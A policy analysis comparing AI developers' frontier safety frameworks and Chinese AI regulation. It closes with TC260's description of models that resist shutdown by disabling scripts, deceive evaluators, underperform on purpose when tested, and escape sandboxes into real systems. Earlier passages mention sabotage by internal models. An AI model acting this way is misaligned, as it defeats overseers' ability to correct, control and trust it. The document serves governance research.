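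Naver's switch from effective compute to performance supports this. Effective compute can grow sixfold, but most measures of performance can't. If a model answers 40 percent of test questions correctly, its score can rise to at most 2.5 times that. Naver partly fixes this by adding that the amount of computing can indicate capability. But raw computing isn't adjusted for better algorithms, so if staff rely on it, a model that improved through more efficient training methods could miss the early test.

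Naver also narrowed the rule by applying the assessment interval only to loss of control, whereas Google DeepMind had applied it to every dangerous capability it tracked, including help with biological weapons. Naver handled misuse through a separate matrix with no timetable, so a Naver model could become much more useful to someone making a weapon without triggering a new misuse assessment.

Naver probably took its phrase for loss of control, "severe disempowerment of the human species", from surveys by AI Impacts, a US research group, or from someone quoting them. The surveys had asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver also left the phrase in English in its Korean text, which suggests that it was borrowed.

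By contrast, Naver's decision to leave tests for "future AI" until its capabilities become clearer is very weak evidence of borrowing from Anthropic. Anthropic had also postponed defining its highest safety levels, but anyone writing a framework could see that it is hard to write tests for models that don't exist yet.

### G42's ladders and its advisers

G42 is the only one of the three non-Western companies known to have had outside help with its framework. G42 describes the document as built on industry best practices and "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR", without specifying what either contributed. The closest match for its two ladders of safeguards is in Google DeepMind's first framework:

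| Rung | Google DeepMind, deployment | G42, deployment | Google DeepMind, security | G42, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Status quo | Basic safeguards | Status quo | No significant risk |
| Second | Measures aimed at the dangerous capability | Monitoring and filtering | Controlled access | Access controls |
| Third | Safety case with red-team validation | Red-teaming and phased rollout | Lockdown of unilateral access | Multi-party access controls |
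| Fourth | Prevention of access | "Maximum safety protocols" | High-trust developer environments | "Maximum security measures" |
| Fifth | – | – | Advanced lockdown | – |

The similarities between G42's mitigation levels and Google DeepMind's are probably not a coincidence. Several levels match in the same order, although Google DeepMind numbered its levels from 0 and G42 from 1. At the third deployment level, both companies put the main emphasis on red-teaming. At the third security level, both limit the ability of one employee acting alone to reach the weights. The names are also nearly the same: G42 has "Deployment Mitigation Levels" and "Security Mitigation Levels", and Google DeepMind's headings are "Deployment Mitigations" and "Security Mitigations".

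Anthropic's safety levels are a weaker match for G42's. They also start at 1, with models that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's first policy used a single scale, with each level setting both deployment and security measures. Anthropic modelled this scale loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which run from 1 to 4. G42 could have taken its numbering from Anthropic, from the biosafety levels or from neither.

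In February 2025, G42 published a framework with a tiered design that it probably took from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind replaced its own tiers that same month, in a new version of its framework that tied security to RAND's scale.

It's hard to separate the advisers' influence from Google DeepMind's. METR had published the first edition of its comparison in August 2024, so it knew Google DeepMind's ladders well and could have recommended them. Because METR was involved, G42's full score on METR's nine elements isn't independent evidence that the framework is good.

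G42 probably also drew on Microsoft for its general principles. G42's summary lists fairness, reliability, safety, privacy, security and inclusiveness. Microsoft's published principles list the same words in the same order, followed by transparency and accountability. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Many companies have similar principles, so the inference rests on the shared order and the close ties between the two companies. It covers only G42's general values and is not evidence that Microsoft shaped the thresholds or safeguards.

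### DeepSeek's European vocabulary

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that developers must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

DeepSeek covers the same areas except radiological and nuclear weapons. The overlap on biological weapons and cyberattacks is weak evidence of borrowing, because nearly every developer covers them. The overlap on manipulation and loss of control is stronger evidence. Besides biological weapons and cyberattacks, the earlier comparison of risks listed five categories that DeepSeek could have chosen, including these two. Picking two of the five at random would produce this pair one time in ten. Developers don't choose at random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the list alone can't prove borrowing.

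Other similarities make the case much stronger. DeepSeek writes about "systemic risk" and "high-impact" capabilities, both terms from the EU AI Act. According to Yicai's Chinese report, DeepSeek also names four sources of risk: capabilities, tendencies, resources and setting. These resemble the Code's sources, which are capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances include a model's access to tools and the way its developer releases it.

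DeepSeek's safety margin also has a European precedent. The EU's Code requires developers to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. METR (2025), a template framework published in August to help developers meet the Code, also calls for "appropriate safety margins". Margins are common in engineering, so this match would be weak evidence by itself. Together with the other matches, it makes it very likely that the Code influenced DeepSeek's policy.

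DeepSeek could have taken its refusal to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable from the Code, the Seoul Commitments, or any framework that followed them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes the Code's matching rule as a duty to base "go/no-go decisions" on whether systemic risks are acceptable. The companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had made much the same promise a year before the Code.

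### The route through Concordia AI

DeepSeek may have taken the European material directly or through Chinese researchers. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the template by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, so this link does not have to be inferred from similar wording.

The framework's omission of nuclear weapons also suggests that it drew on the template, whose red lines don't cover nuclear or radiological weapons either. A framework based only on the EU's list would have had to drop them. Its coverage of chemical weapons could have come from the EU's list or from the laboratory's technical reports, which describe testing for biological and chemical risks together.

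DeepSeek could have learned the European terms from Concordia AI, which it had hired to assess V4 Pro. The European AI Office had chosen Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on what outside evaluators of general-purpose models need, so Concordia AI would have known the terms well. Its tests with and without guardrails also resemble DeepSeek's guardrail-free evaluation, though either organisation could have suggested the idea to the other.

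Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI aligned version 1.0 of their template with ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, with a related ISO standard for AI, and with a Chinese national standard. Three of the template's six stages (risk identification, analysis and evaluation) have the same names as stages in ISO 31000. The EU's Code is organised in a similar way, so some of the likeness between the Chinese and European texts probably comes from ordinary risk management practice.

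The "red line" idea was already familiar in China. Scientists from China and Western countries agreed on five red lines at their Beijing dialogue in March 2024, and DeepSeek's analysis also covers five. The matching number is weak evidence of borrowing, because the scientists' list and the template overlap only partly. The scientists' list included power-seeking and deception, while the template has a red line for manipulation.

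The publication dates don't show whether the template took its risk areas from the EU Code. Version 1.0 and the final Code both appeared in July 2025, but drafts of the Code had been public for months. Version 2.0 came out a year later, which left plenty of time to study the final Code. A citation of the Code in version 2.0 would support the idea that the EU influenced DeepSeek through the Shanghai template.

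Google DeepMind's framework is another possible source for the coverage of manipulation. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that the company added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework. Google DeepMind gave harmful manipulation its own category in September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code, which Google had signed. The Code may therefore have influenced the American and Chinese texts separately.

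### What appears to be DeepSeek's own

DeepSeek's tiers have partial precedents. The EU's Code lets a developer do less testing on a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", one whose risks a developer has already assessed as acceptable. Whether a model met Meta's old "uniquely enable" threshold also depended on what other models could do.

A European reference model has to be safe, but DeepSeek chooses its references because they are strong, so a dangerous open-weight model could set the bar for its lowest tier. DeepSeek also uses two sets of references, open and closed, to produce three tiers with different release rules. The general idea of comparing models is not DeepSeek's own, but the tiers appear to be, since no earlier framework in this comparison has that arrangement.

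DeepSeek's separate approval for open weights has even less precedent. Its approval to offer a model through the website or API doesn't carry over to the weights. G42 reserves its lowest security level for models it might release openly, but doesn't describe a second decision for a model it already offers as a service. DeepSeek's rule fits a company that distributes the same model both ways. TechNode reports that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights. It therefore couldn't keep all its models on its own servers, as most US companies do with their strongest models, and needed a rule for deciding which ones to publish.

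| Provision in DeepSeek's policy | Likely origin | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Shanghai template 2.0 | Strong, because DeepSeek reportedly refers to it |
| Four risk areas | EU Code, probably through the template | Fairly strong on the origin, weaker on the route |
| Capabilities, tendencies, resources and setting | EU Code | Fairly strong |
| Refusal when risk is unacceptable | Seoul Commitments, the EU Code or another framework | Too common to trace |
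| Tiers set by reference models | DeepSeek, with partial precedents | Moderate |
| Separate approval for open weights | DeepSeek | Moderate |

### Borrowing among US developers

Western companies also borrowed from one another. METR proposed the general design in 2023, Anthropic adopted it that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. All three used "effective compute" to schedule their tests. They chose different multiples of it but kept the term and the reasoning behind it, which suggests that the later companies had read their competitors' policies and disagreed only about the number.

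Amazon's later "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" in name and purpose. OpenAI added a clause on competitors' weaker safeguards in April 2025, six months after Anthropic published a similar one. The developers share staff, advisers and an industry body, so ideas can spread between them without direct copying.

The nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* are good evidence that the frameworks share a structure, but weaker evidence that companies copied one another. The twelve companies on METR's list had all signed the Seoul Commitments, which already called for thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights, accountability and a halt when risks become too high. A company could have written a framework from those commitments without reading any other developer's policy.

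Seven of the twelve frameworks include tests designed to draw out a model's full ability, although the Seoul Commitments don't ask for them. A poor test can make a dangerous model look weak, and someone writing a framework with only accountability in mind could easily miss that problem. Those who included the tests probably learned of it from earlier frameworks, METR's advice or their own researchers.

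Templates will make borrowing more common, but METR has made some of it easier to trace. In a November 2025 revision of its template, METR (2025) marks text derived from California's Senate Bill 53 and separates it from other material, such as its own example methods. If developers labeled their frameworks similarly, readers could tell which clauses a law required and which the company chose.

### Does borrowing help?

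Copying can be an easy way to spread a good practice. The best example is G42's multi-party access control, which is meant to prevent one employee from taking a model alone. Banks have long required two people to open a vault, and Google DeepMind had already applied the same principle to model weights, so G42 could adopt it without first suffering a theft. The control works for nearly any company that keeps its weights private, whatever products it sells.

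Naver's sixfold rule made reasonable sense for a company training its own large models, despite the confusion over performance. It makes much less sense for a shopping service that combines several models, some from other companies. Naver may not know how much computation another company used for training, and a service can become more dangerous without any new training, for example if Naver lets the same model make payments.

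Some borrowed clauses were also less proven than the term "tested practice" implies. Three US developers chose twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases for the same purpose within eight months, which suggests that the numbers were informed guesses. Anthropic extended its time limit from three to six months in October 2024, but Naver kept three months until 2026 without explaining why that interval suited its models.

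Borrowing a clause seems helpful when both companies face the problem it addresses, and risky when the clause depends on how the first company builds or releases its models. DeepSeek mostly followed this distinction. It took its list of dangers from other frameworks, since a biological weapon is equally dangerous whoever trained the model, but wrote its own rules for releasing weights.

Borrowing also makes agreement between frameworks weaker evidence that a risk is serious. If Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and the Shanghai template all took harmful manipulation from the EU's Code, their agreement provides much less evidence than three separate investigations would. Shared language would still make international rules easier to negotiate. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in January 2025 that the growing consensus between Chinese and Western companies could become an informal route to such rules.

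## Provisions found in US frameworks and missing from the others

Five provisions in US frameworks have spread to the others much less than lists of risks or tiered safeguards have. They are a rule for halting development, a rule for models that only staff use, a written safety case before release, assessment by outsiders with real access, and protection for staff who raise concerns. All five make it harder for a company to take a serious risk without anyone noticing or objecting.

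In the table, a missing provision counts as a gap only if no state rule already imposes the duty and the duty applies to both the company's models and the way it releases them. A question mark marks an uncertain judgement. All the DeepSeek judgements are uncertain because its internal policy may contain provisions that its summary leaves out. The US counts are out of the nine US frameworks on METR's December 2025 list, which includes one from Magic, a coding start-up.

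| Provision | US frameworks (of 9) | DeepSeek | G42 | Naver 2.0 | Shanghai template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | 7 in December 2025 | Part: gap? | Has it | Not found: gap | Has it, as advice |
| Models used only in-house | At least 3 | Not found: gap? | Not found: does not apply? | Not found: does not apply? | Not found: gap? |
| Written safety case | 1, plus 2 close equivalents | Part: gap? | Part: gap? | Part: state rule? | Part: gap? |
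| Outsiders with real access | 1 firm duty | Not found: gap? | Part: gap? | Part: gap | Not found: gap? |
| Protection for staff | At least 4 | Not found: gap? | Part: gap? | Not found: state rule? | Not found: gap? |

The Shanghai template's last stage is risk governance, so an analyst should look there before reporting that it lacks outside assessment or staff protection.

### Halting development

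Meta had the plainest US clause on halting development. It promised "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes this clause from a framework that Meta has since replaced. Amazon and xAI were the only US companies on METR's list with no conditions for halting development, though both had conditions for halting deployment.

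Provisions for halting development and deployment aren't exclusively American. METR also found both in G42's framework, and the Shanghai template recommends suspending development, deployment or both when a model crosses a red line.

DeepSeek has only part of the provision. The remedies Phoenix Technology lists all apply to releases that DeepSeek has judged too risky. DeepSeek also tests models during training, so its staff could stop a run, but no published account mentions a test result that would require them to. This looks like a gap, since thieves could steal a dangerous model, or staff could use it, before its release.

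The lack of a halting clause is a clearer gap in Naver's framework, which applies to teams that develop models as well as to those that run services. The English text has no condition for stopping either kind of work. Even if Naver's models are too weak to need such a clause now, it would impose almost no burden until a model came near the threshold, and it's much easier to agree on one before then.

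### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven months earlier, METR had listed all four among the seven US companies whose frameworks provided for halting development.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It has revised the text four times since, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

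Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

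This is a fairly good argument against an unconditional pledge, but every leading developer can make it about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them stops. It also assumes that a pause would have little influence on rivals or governments, which is hard to know in advance.

Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

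- Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

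If Anthropic and a careless competitor are both about to build such a model, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. This is probably the most likely case, and the one in which the old pledge would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but this does not oblige it to pause.

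The new text is stricter in one respect. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only had to inform them.

People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, argues that readers easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But Anthropic's change log describes the 2024 version as keeping a "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. In its ordinary sense, that is a pledge to pause, and the Future of Life Institute recommends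 that Anthropic restore it.

Anthropic has since been more cautious than the new text requires. On 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The chief executive's essay from that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), has a section on the company's "voluntary actions". A company that pauses without having pledged to can end the pause whenever it likes, without breaking its framework or having to explain why.

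### Models used only inside the company

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. Staff may use it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor, and a model with bad tendencies could sabotage that work.

Anthropic has the most detailed clause. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, which must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. At a minimum, that includes "any internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

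The weakness of these provisions is that they only require disclosure. Anthropic could use a model for weeks before publishing anything, and the 30 days begin only when its own staff reach a conclusion. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does describe a review process before internal deployment, so its practice may be stricter than its policy.

Google DeepMind added internal deployment to its framework in September 2025. OpenAI's framework already covers "Critical" models during development, but the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks, which partly explains why US frameworks are ahead on this provision.

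DeepSeek's policy has two release channels, hosted services and open weights, and the published accounts don't cover a model released through neither. This could easily happen under the policy. DeepSeek can't publish the weights of an L3 model that has no safety margin, and it might also decide that offering the model through the API is too risky. Its engineers would still have strong reasons to use the model on DeepSeek's own servers. This looks like a gap, although the internal policy may well address it.

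The provision on monitoring internal use probably doesn't apply to G42 and Naver yet. Neither is known to have an unreleased model near the frontier, and monitoring takes staff and money, unlike a halting clause. That judgement would change if either company started using strong agents for its own AI research. The omission is harder to justify in the Shanghai template, because the template is advice for all developers of general-purpose models, including those that will build the strongest ones.

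### Written safety cases

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In a safety case for an AI model, the developer has to explain why the model's test scores make it acceptable to go ahead, not just report them.

Google DeepMind has the strongest US commitment to safety cases. When it announced version 3.0 of its framework, it promised "safety case reviews" before the external launch of any model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. It extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's written record of why it accepts a model's risks and Anthropic's risk reports come close.

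Anthropic's August risk report gives an example of such an argument. Its case that Anthropic's models won't cause a catastrophe through sabotage consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from their known faults is low, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. Critics can dispute each claim separately. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its case, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

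Anthropic doesn't tie these reports to releases, though it publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model. Google DeepMind's promise is better timed, but the company doesn't commit to publishing the argument.

DeepSeek has part of this. Before publishing an L3 model's weights, it must complete a red-line analysis that amounts to a safety case. ChinaTechNews reports that it must also include a "confirmation statement" in the model card, setting out the risks it evaluated and why it published the model. But the record of the margin is internal, so outsiders have no written argument to examine. The accounts don't mention a similar argument for hosted models.

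G42 promises to keep design and risk records that could support a safety case, but its summary doesn't require anyone to assemble them into an argument. The Shanghai template comes closer by requiring a threat scenario for each red line.

Naver's nearest equivalent is the impact assessment it does before launching a high-impact service in its "special domain". South Korea's AI Basic Act defines that domain, so a state rule covers at least some of the same issues. This judgement is uncertain because a general chatbot with dangerous knowledge of biology could fall outside it.

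### Outside assessors

Anthropic is the only US developer here whose framework firmly requires outside review. It commits to "complete a full external review process" only when a risk report both covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The reviewer receives a version with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The Trust approves the choice of reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

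It isn't clear whether the duty applies yet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Anthropic defines "highly capable" model by model, so it could plausibly argue that it has crossed the threshold as a company but still has no model that triggers a compulsory review.

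Even when the duty applies, reviewers receive a document and some answers to their questions, but the framework doesn't guarantee them access to the model, the staff or the monitoring systems. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did more than their frameworks require.

In October Anthropic gave METR staff much the same access as an employee, similar to how some regulators place examiners inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", outside organisations that examine its work from inside the company.

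| Arrangement | Where the duty comes from | What the outsiders see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Framework | Nearly unredacted risk report | Confidential information |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Framework | Whether staff followed procedures | No promise to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Separate arrangement | Much of what employees see | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
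| Anthropic's other evaluators | Separate arrangements | Less than METR | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Separate agreements | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Commission for one model | The model's answers through an API | DeepSeek had no veto |

Anthropic's framework, last revised in July, does not include the METR arrangement, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Either company could end its arrangement without changing its framework. OpenAI's right to request delays could also matter a lot, since a warning is much less useful a month after a launch than before it.

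DeepSeek has no known clause on outside assessment, but it has commissioned such an assessment from Concordia AI, which designed and ran the tests alone. They agreed the fee in advance, so DeepSeek couldn't pay more for a good result. The tests were black-box, so the evaluators saw the model's outputs but not its internal workings or DeepSeek's training records.

Researchers can inspect open weights once DeepSeek publishes them, so a duty to arrange access after release would add little. The lack of such a duty before release, when DeepSeek decides whether to publish, is probably a real gap.

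G42 partly meets this provision with a yearly external review, but its summary doesn't specify what reviewers may see. Naver also partly meets it by seeking advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions. But Naver chooses when to ask, and doesn't promise the experts any access or let them publish their findings. This is a gap whether Naver builds models or services, because outside experts could test either.

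### Protection for staff

Employees often know about a broken promise long before an outside assessor does. Anthropic's clause on reporting breaches is again the most detailed, and promises that "we will protect reporters from retaliation". Staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, and has a separate anti-retaliation policy on its website.

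OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI also mention reporting channels or protections in their frameworks, but in less detail. Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, regardless of their company's framework.

A written whistleblowing policy is weak evidence of how a company treats whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute considered the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but found it "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

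The same assessment advised DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy. The accounts of its new framework don't mention one. General Chinese rules on reporting offences would not clearly protect an engineer who reported a breach of a voluntary policy, so DeepSeek probably lacks whistleblower protection. G42 investigates non-compliance and expects staff to escalate it, but doesn't promise to protect them from retaliation.

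A general South Korean law protects people who report breaches of listed statutes in the public interest, and it may cover part of what Naver's framework leaves out. It would protect an employee who reported an illegal service, but probably not one who reported that a team had skipped a safety evaluation that only Naver's framework requires.

### What the non-Western texts add

US frameworks lack some useful provisions, most importantly DeepSeek's separate approval for open weights. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA have all published weights and so face the same problem, but most US frameworks treat release as a single decision. OpenAI's tests of deliberately retrained versions of gpt-oss were stricter than any known DeepSeek tests. However, OpenAI chose to run them for that release, whereas DeepSeek requires a guardrail-free evaluation of every open-weight model.

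DeepSeek's reported separation of evaluation teams from release teams also has few US counterparts. US developers mostly describe who receives test results but not whom the testers work for.

Naver's framework adds a service-level check. A US framework that tests one model at a time could miss a danger that appears only when a product combines several models. Naver also gives users a channel for reporting problems and uses what it learns in later safety evaluations. US companies have such channels too, but they rarely make users' reports part of their frameworks.

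## Safety duties in state rules and in company policies

A provision missing from a company's framework matters less if the law already requires it. Some people argue on these grounds that Chinese developers need no detailed frameworks because the state regulates them. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports a related view among many Chinese experts, who feel that China has already built a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance while the US lacks even a basic federal one.

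The claim holds for some duties but not for those that frontier frameworks mainly cover. Chinese law requires companies to test a public chatbot's answers before launch. It doesn't clearly require them to test whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it mostly doesn't regulate the release of open weights. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a framework, but lets them choose their own thresholds.

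### What Chinese law requires before a launch

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other state bodies. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, but not to companies that only research models or use them internally.

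Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include nearly every general chatbot, must also register with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains. The provider must show that the service upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. If a provider refuses to correct a serious breach, regulators can suspend the service.

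The company usually tests the service itself and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Regulators then test the model with their own questions before accepting the filing. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model normally goes through a lighter local registration.

The national standard on basic safety requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests. It is recommended, not compulsory (hence the "T"), but companies have little choice in practice but to follow it, because regulators use it to judge filings. Besides meeting the 90 percent pass rate for sampled answers, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. These questions cover 31 risks related to content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service.

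These are strict tests with published pass marks, which most frontier frameworks don't offer. But they measure the content a model produces, so a filter on the company's servers can hide a dangerous ability. Testing the model without guardrails, as DeepSeek requires for open weights, could reveal it.

Chinese standards writers have considered including the more severe risks. In a technical document of February 2024, TC260 asked providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The first national standards on AI security followed in 2025, and AI Safety in China found that they still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

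### Zhang Linghan on research and open weights

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, is a lead drafter of one of the two main expert proposals for a Chinese AI law. In 2025, Zhang and several colleagues described the current rules in *Science*. According to AI Safety in China, they argue that Chinese regulation helps innovation by focusing on companies that provide AI services and exempting scientific research and open-sourcing models.

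A developer that publishes its weights therefore still has to register its own chatbot, but not the release of the weights. DeepSeek's policy places its strictest conditions on the decision to release them. The group recognises the problem. It mentions "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, suggests "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and urges Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that their safety measures work.

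This is probably the best piece of evidence against the claim that regulation makes frameworks unnecessary. The group knows the rules as well as anyone, and it asked developers to do more than the rules require, even though it includes staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, who had a commercial reason to argue that existing regulation was enough.

China may yet close part of the gap. Experts were still circulating draft AI laws in October 2026, but these were not legally binding. China has also introduced new export controls on AI, which AI Safety in China described that month as "not the end of open weight".

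### The Cybersecurity Law and incident reports

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and creates no binding obligations for developers.

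Companies have a legal duty to report some incidents. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Separate CAC rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure.

TC260 added more detailed guidelines for generative AI in September 2025. They sort incidents involving harmful content, data and cyberattacks into four levels of severity. For example, a mass leak of sensitive personal data is level 2, while large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is level 1. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams, run drills and monitor model inputs and outputs.

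AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines and none to loss of control. If a developer's unreleased model disabled its own shutdown script, the staff who noticed would have no obvious duty to report it, because no illegal content would have reached the public and there might be no damage to a network.

The Chinese government expects serious AI emergencies, and in February 2025 it listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that developers' frameworks could provide the plan's missing early stages, since a threshold set in advance gives warning before anyone is hurt. It recommends that regulators require both catastrophic-risk evaluations and frameworks, which implies that Chinese law does not already do so.

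### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the state institute that anonymised most of its July 2025 test results, has come closer than the regulators to testing for dangerous capabilities. In a November 2025 report, it evaluated 15 coding models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

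That is a good measure of misuse because it shows how much a model helps someone who couldn't have written the attack alone. It differs from a full capability test. A model can do badly because it is good at hacking or because it refuses too rarely, and these problems need different remedies. AI Safety in China reports that most of the coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against this kind of misuse.

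CAICT is a research institute, so a poor result doesn't stop a release. Its priorities also differ from those of frontier frameworks. The same newsletter issue describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, that ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term.

In the foreword to its 2026 report on AI safety governance (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*), CAICT writes that testing has become harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly. It concludes that industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action, which suggests that this state institute does not think regulation already provides one.

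### TC260's Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is the broadest official Chinese statement on AI risk, and it sorts the risks into three classes:

| Class | Where the risk comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing systems | Invented answers, poisoned data, stolen weights |
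| Application | The way people and agents use AI | Agents exceeding their permissions, robots injuring people, cheaper cyberattacks |
| Derived | AI's wider effects | Harm to social structures, ethics and the environment; AI escaping human control |

The risk classes partly overlap. TC260 treats a model's unauthorised behaviour as an inherent risk, an agent's autonomous cyberattack as an application risk, and AI escaping human control as a derived risk. A single incident could involve all three, so a company that assigned each class to a different team might miss the connection.

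#### How TC260 grades risks

TC260 grades a risk by how intelligent the AI is, the setting in which people use it, and how widely they use it. Countermeasures should match the grade. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* shows that this approach dates from the previous version of the framework.

A model used as a homework helper in a single school would score low on setting and scale. If a power company let the same model control the electricity grid, the setting alone would call for much stronger measures, although the model's intelligence hadn't changed. Grading a model partly by how it is used is closer to Naver's matrix of services than to OpenAI's thresholds.

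Of the grading criteria, only the level of intelligence resembles a capability threshold. It is a crude measure, because a narrow biological model may contain far more information about pathogens than a highly intelligent model does. Grading by setting and scale works poorly for open-weight models, a problem Naver's matrix shares.

#### Models that deceive evaluators or resist shutdown

TC260 is most specific about frontier risks in a passage on unexpected model behaviour. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It adds that the model may deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

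A box in the TC260 text gives cases from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to stop. Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and entered real systems outside it. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control or interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

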